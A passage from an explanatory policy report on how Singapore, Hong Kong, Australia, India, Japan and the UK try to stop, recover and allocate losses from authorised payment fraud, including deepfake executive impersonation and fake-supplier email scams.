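In October 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, announced that banks would have to block suspicious transactions of more than S$25,000 or hold them for 24 hours. *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams* (Tham, 2024) explains that the rule targets accounts that criminals are emptying quickly, meaning those that lose more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 within a day.

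The big retail banks began these holds on 15 October 2025, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The association's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) limit them to personal accounts at seven banks. Someone who tries to send S$60,000 of their S$100,000 savings to a stranger may have to wait a day. The holds would not apply to a company sending US$36 million, although its bank may still stop the payment under its own fraud monitoring.

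Among the known company frauds, a 24-hour hold might have been just long enough to save the money in the finance director case of March 2025, but it would have caught only the latest payments in the chairman case and probably none at Arup.

Under the personal rule, customers cannot avoid the hold by approving a payee in advance, so criminals cannot talk them into doing so. The same restriction would suit companies well.

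Since July 2025, Singapore's police have also been able to stop a victim from paying. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that police can order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days and can be extended five times, for a maximum of about six months. It is a last resort for people who refuse to believe they are being deceived.

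The ministry describes these orders in terms of individuals and their daily expenses, so they poorly suit a finance director spending an employer's money. If police learn of such a payment in time, they can also call the real head office, which is easier than using an order.

### Going after the receiving account

Singapore's newest law is more useful to companies because it targets the criminals' accounts, whoever the victim is. Parliament passed it on 9 September 2026 (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) lets the minister decide when it takes effect.

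The law lets police order a bank to disable an account for up to 30 days, renewable once for another 30, if they suspect it has been or will be used for a scam. Goh (2026) told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that this threshold is lower than the existing one so that police can act before any money arrives. An order can name a particular account or set out conditions for spotting suspicious ones.

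Police can also order banks, phone companies and online services to disclose account information. They plan to exchange it through a platform called the National Scams List. For example, if a phone company notices a number scammers are using, police may be able to connect it to a bank account due to receive a payment.

Banks had worried that customers would sue them for sharing confidential information. The law protects a bank that discloses information to the authorities, or blocks an account on its own initiative for up to 30 days, as long as it acts in good faith and with reasonable care. Voluntary blocking is protected only if the bank's suspicion is based at least partly on information from a police order.

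There is some early evidence that sharing information works. Goh said when he closed the debate that, in a pilot, each suspicious account police passed to the banks led the banks to find one more on average. He did not say how many of those accounts turned out to be fraudulent, or how many belonged to companies.

An account only a few weeks old, like those the three Singapore teenagers allegedly opened, may leave few traces to share.

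The law also applies to the messaging accounts that criminals use to pose as executives. Someone who sells a WhatsApp account faces up to three years in prison if they had reason to believe the buyer would use it for crime. If the seller was paid, a court will presume they knew. Large online services that ignore anti-scam requirements face penalties of up to S$10 million. Goh justified that figure partly by citing the S$4.9 million lost in the fake meeting with the prime minister.

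None of this requires anyone to recognise a deepfake. MAS dealt with that problem in a paper for financial institutions on 18 September 2025, a date given in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs* lists its recommendations, which include:

- tests that a face presented to the bank belongs to a live person
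- deepfake detectors on employees' laptops and phones
- extra verification for high-risk transactions, with duties split between staff

Linklaters considers these standards extremely high and notes that MAS did not specify how smaller institutions should apply them in proportion to their risks. The measures mainly protect a bank against impersonation of its customers or staff. In executive impersonation, the fraudster uses the fake voice on a WhatsApp or Zoom call with the customer's employee, so the bank does not hear it.

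In March 2025, MAS and the police issued an advisory telling companies that suspect fraud to call their bank immediately to block the payment, and to report the fraud to the police. In some of the fake meetings, impostors had posed as MAS officials.

Singapore's police and banks also try to reach victims before they report a scam. In September and October 2026, police worked with four banks to disrupt more than 900 scam attempts and prevent losses of over S$35 million, according to AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026). That is about S$39,000 an attempt, so the operation probably helped mostly individuals. Zaidi (2026), in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*, reports that MAS will start a study in early 2027 for a system that looks for suspicious transactions across many banks. Such a system could address the main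 weakness in the current checks, which is that each bank sees only its own side of a transfer.

### Hong Kong and Australia

Hong Kong relies heavily on warnings before payment. Its police keep a database called Scameter, which lists phone numbers, websites and accounts linked to fraud, and banks use it to alert customers who are about to pay a listed account. The alerts began with the city's instant payment system in 2023 and later spread to internet banking and bank branches. They can stop a payment to an account that has already received stolen money, but a new mule account will not be on the list.

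Hong Kong's banks began sharing information about suspicious company accounts in 2023, through a platform called FINEST. An amendment to the Banking Ordinance extended this to individuals' accounts in November 2025 and gave the banks legal protection. The initial focus on companies suits cases of executive impersonation, because the payment for a supposed acquisition usually goes to a company. The scheme is voluntary, unlike Singapore's disclosure orders.

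The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, has also included deepfake detection in its trials of generative AI with banks. Detection could help banks reject applicants who use someone else's face to open an account, as criminals with lost identity cards allegedly did in Hong Kong. That would make mule accounts harder to get, but it could not help a company spot a fake finance chief on a video call.

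Australian banks began introducing a national payee-name check in July 2025. It shows customers whether the name they enter matches, nearly matches or does not match the name on the account. Banks previously processed such payments by account number and ignored the name. The check covers only accounts in Australia, so it does not verify the payee's name when a company wires money to Hong Kong.

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It lets the government designate industries, starting with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, that must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties, and more than one business may have to contribute.

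The framework protects individuals and small businesses. It would not cover a multinational like Arup, even though the same kind of criminal might target its employees. Legislators may have assumed that large companies can protect themselves, and such companies can afford better controls than individuals can. But when banks close mule accounts to protect individuals, criminals who target companies will also have fewer accounts to use.

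### India and Japan

Banks in India and Japan also show payers who owns an account. The Reserve Bank of India gave banks until April 2025 to offer a name lookup on the country's two main systems for larger transfers. Japanese banks have long displayed the account holder's name before a domestic transfer. As in Australia, the check is more useful against a fake supplier than a fake acquisition, and it does not cover accounts abroad.

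Japan also has an unusual law, in force since 2008, that lets banks freeze an account criminals have used and share the remaining money among the victims, who do not each have to sue the account holder. Because the repayments come only from that account, the law helps only if the bank freezes it before the criminals empty it.

### How a stop-payment request travels

Suppose a company in Singapore discovers that it has wired money to a criminal's account abroad. The request to stop the money usually goes through these steps:

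1. The company calls its bank, which contacts the receiving bank and tries to recall the payment. The receiving bank will often refuse to return money without the account holder's consent or a legal order.
2. The company reports the fraud to the police. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre has had bank staff working alongside its officers since 2019, so it can trace local transfers quickly.
3. If the money has left the country, the centre contacts its foreign counterpart directly or sends a request through Interpol.
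4. The foreign police, or a government unit that investigates suspicious payments, get the receiving bank to freeze the account under local law.
5. If some of the money has already moved, investigators follow it and repeat the process at the next bank.
6. The authorities establish who owns the frozen money before they return it.

The company can start the second step before finishing the first, and the bank can alert the police itself, as HSBC did in March 2025.

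FRONTIER+ and I-GRIP both help with the third step. FRONTIER+ links only its member anti-scam centres, whereas I-GRIP can reach police in any Interpol member country, so it is far more useful when the money goes to a country without a member centre. Neither lets Singapore's police freeze a foreign account themselves, so the result depends on how quickly the other country acts.

A bank can also start the process before the victim does. In December 2026, DBS Bank alerted Singapore's police to what turned out to be proceeds of an investment scam, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore, HK police, FBI and DBS Bank seize $28.9m* (2026). The police seized about US$22.3 million with help from the FBI and Hong Kong's anti-scam centre, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Under Frontier+ Leads To Seizure Of USD 22.3 Million* (2026). Although this was a different kind of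 fraud, it shows that a bank can help police seize stolen money by looking closely at what passes through its accounts.

### The US$42.3 million sent to Timor-Leste

On 15 July 2024, an employee of a Singapore commodity firm received an email that appeared to come from a supplier and asked for payment to a new account in Timor-Leste. According to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over USD 40 Million* (2024), the criminals had replaced an "i" in the supplier's address with an "l". The employee sent US$42.3 million on 19 July. The case led to the largest published recovery in a Singapore company fraud.

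This was more than the criminals took from Arup or from the company with the fake chairman, and police describe no call, cloned voice or video. The firm apparently owed the supplier the money, so the criminals only had to redirect the payment, without inventing a reason for it or persuading anyone to keep it secret.

The real supplier told the firm on 23 July that it had not been paid. The firm reported the fraud the same day, and Singapore's police contacted Timor-Leste and asked Interpol for help through I-GRIP. By the next day, the authorities in Timor-Leste had found and frozen US$39 million. *Record breaking recovery*, published by the Egmont Group, an international association of financial intelligence units, credits Timor-Leste's unit with freezing the account.

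Police in Timor-Leste then arrested seven people and recovered more than US$2 million. Together, the authorities stopped about US$41 million, or 97% of the loss.

The response was impressively fast, but the firm was also lucky. Nobody reported the fraud until four days after the payment, yet 92% of the money was still in the first account. The payment went out on a Friday, so the weekend may have delayed the criminals. It may also have been hard to move such a large sum out of a small country without attracting attention. The criminals in the chairman case probably found it easier to move money through Singapore and Hong Kong.

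Supplier fraud is also easier to detect than a fake acquisition, because the real supplier is waiting for the money and will eventually ask where it is. When someone impersonating the chairman orders the purchase of a company, no real seller is expecting payment, so the victim may not discover the fraud until someone asks the chairman.

A smaller case from January 2025 fits this explanation. A Singapore trading company paid more than S$300,000 to an account in the United Arab Emirates after an email from a fake supplier on 7 January. The real supplier exposed the fraud a week later. I-GRIP helped police recover all the money, and the company got it back, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than SGD 300,000* (2025). For the Timor-Leste case, Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024)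 reported only that the authorities were taking steps to return the funds.

Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports that Singapore and Oman later used I-GRIP to block the US$6.6 million sent to another fake supplier. In all three cases, the criminals used email and the money went to one foreign account. Police chose which cases to publicise, so these three cannot show how often a request succeeds. No I-GRIP success against a fake executive is as well documented.

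### Who bears the loss

If nobody recovers the money, a large company usually bears any loss its insurance doesn't cover. This is because the company gave its bank a valid instruction, and the bank's basic duty is to carry out such instructions promptly.

In the leading English decision, *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded an individual customer, Fiona Philipp, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have realised she was being defrauded and refused to make the payments. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no such duty when the customer had personally and clearly authorised the payment. It allowed her to pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

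Because a company can act only through its staff, another question is whether the employee had authority to bind it. Banks must be careful when a signatory appears to be stealing from the company. In 2023, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal ruled against Citibank over payments from an Indonesian insurer's account because signatories had sent company money to insiders in circumstances that should have made the bank ask questions.

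A deceived finance director, unlike a dishonest one, believes the payment is for the company's benefit, so the bank can argue that he had full authority even though he was wrong about the facts. A company may therefore have a better claim against its bank when its finance director steals from it than when a fraudster deceives him. Hong Kong and Singapore courts do not have to follow *Philipp*, but a company that sues there would have to explain why its case is different.

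Special compensation rules rarely help victims of this fraud. Singapore's loss-sharing framework can make banks and phone companies pay if they fail in set duties, but it covers phishing, in which criminals use stolen details to make the payment, and not cases in which a finance director sends the money himself. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026), from the debate on the September 2026 law, argued that anti-scam work should do more to provide restitution to victims. The powers that Goh described are meant to stop money from reaching criminals, and do not require anyone to repay a loss.

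That leaves a claim against the holders of the receiving accounts, like the one Nikkei America brought in Hong Kong.

### Should banks have to pay?

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards making banks pay for authorised payment fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule covers only domestic payments by individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so Arup would not qualify. The £85,000 limit is also only about 0.4% of what Arup sent.

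Supporters of such rules argue that banks will stop more fraud if they lose money when they fail to stop it. The receiving bank decides whom to accept as a customer, and it can see what a victim cannot, such as that an account is three weeks old or that money never stays in it for more than an hour. If the victim bears every loss, the receiving bank has less reason to spend money on catching mule accounts.

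Banks argue that automatic reimbursement would make customers less careful and encourage false claims. They say they would also have to delay many genuine payments, which would seriously harm companies that trade internationally. They also object to paying for frauds that begin on someone else's service, such as a WhatsApp message or a spoofed phone call. Australia's framework partly addresses this last objection by placing duties on phone companies and platforms too.

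The banks' argument is strongest when the sending bank's customer is a large company. The company knows whether it is planning an acquisition and could verify the request with one call to the real chairman, while its bank would have to guess. If banks insured such payments for free, companies would also have less reason to maintain the controls that work best.

The argument against making banks share the loss is much weaker for the receiving bank, because even a careful victim cannot tell that a shell company's owner gave a stranger the account login. A rule that made the receiving bank pay part of the loss when it ignored obvious signs of a mule account would put the cost on the business that could have prevented the loss. In cross-border cases, though, that bank is often abroad, and a regulator in Singapore cannot easily impose such a rule on a bank in Dubai.

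### Should voice cloning be a crime?

In its March 2026 assessment, Interpol urged governments to criminalise the malicious use of generative AI for "impersonation, voice cloning, and associated social engineering". It did not propose the wording of an offence or a penalty.

Deceiving a company into sending money is already a crime, with or without a cloned voice, as the charges in the US indictment show. A new offence that applied only after a successful fraud would therefore add little, except perhaps a longer sentence. It could also be harder to prove, because the defence could argue that the caller had imitated the voice without cloning it.

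An offence could be more useful if it applied before any money was stolen, for example to someone who clones a finance chief's voice for a fraudster or sells the clone in a ready-made identity kit. Prosecutors could then use the software and audio files as evidence, and would not need a recording of a phone call. The law would have to distinguish these people from film studios, comedians and patients who have lost their voices, so it would probably have to require proof that the person intended or expected a fraud.

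China's regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services that offer voice editing to tell users to get consent from the person whose voice they edit. This duty falls on the service, so criminals can avoid it by using foreign or privately run software.

Singapore passed its anti-scam law six months after Interpol's recommendation. Lawmakers concentrated on the bank accounts, phone lines and online accounts that scammers need, and none of the three aims Goh set out for the law was to punish voice cloning. This is a sensible priority, because police can find and freeze an account without proving who or what was speaking on the phone.

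Technology companies have so far made voluntary promises. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* (2026) reports that eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord against online scams at the fraud summit in March. The accord sets shared expectations on prevention, detection and public awareness. No bank or company that specialises in voice cloning signed it.
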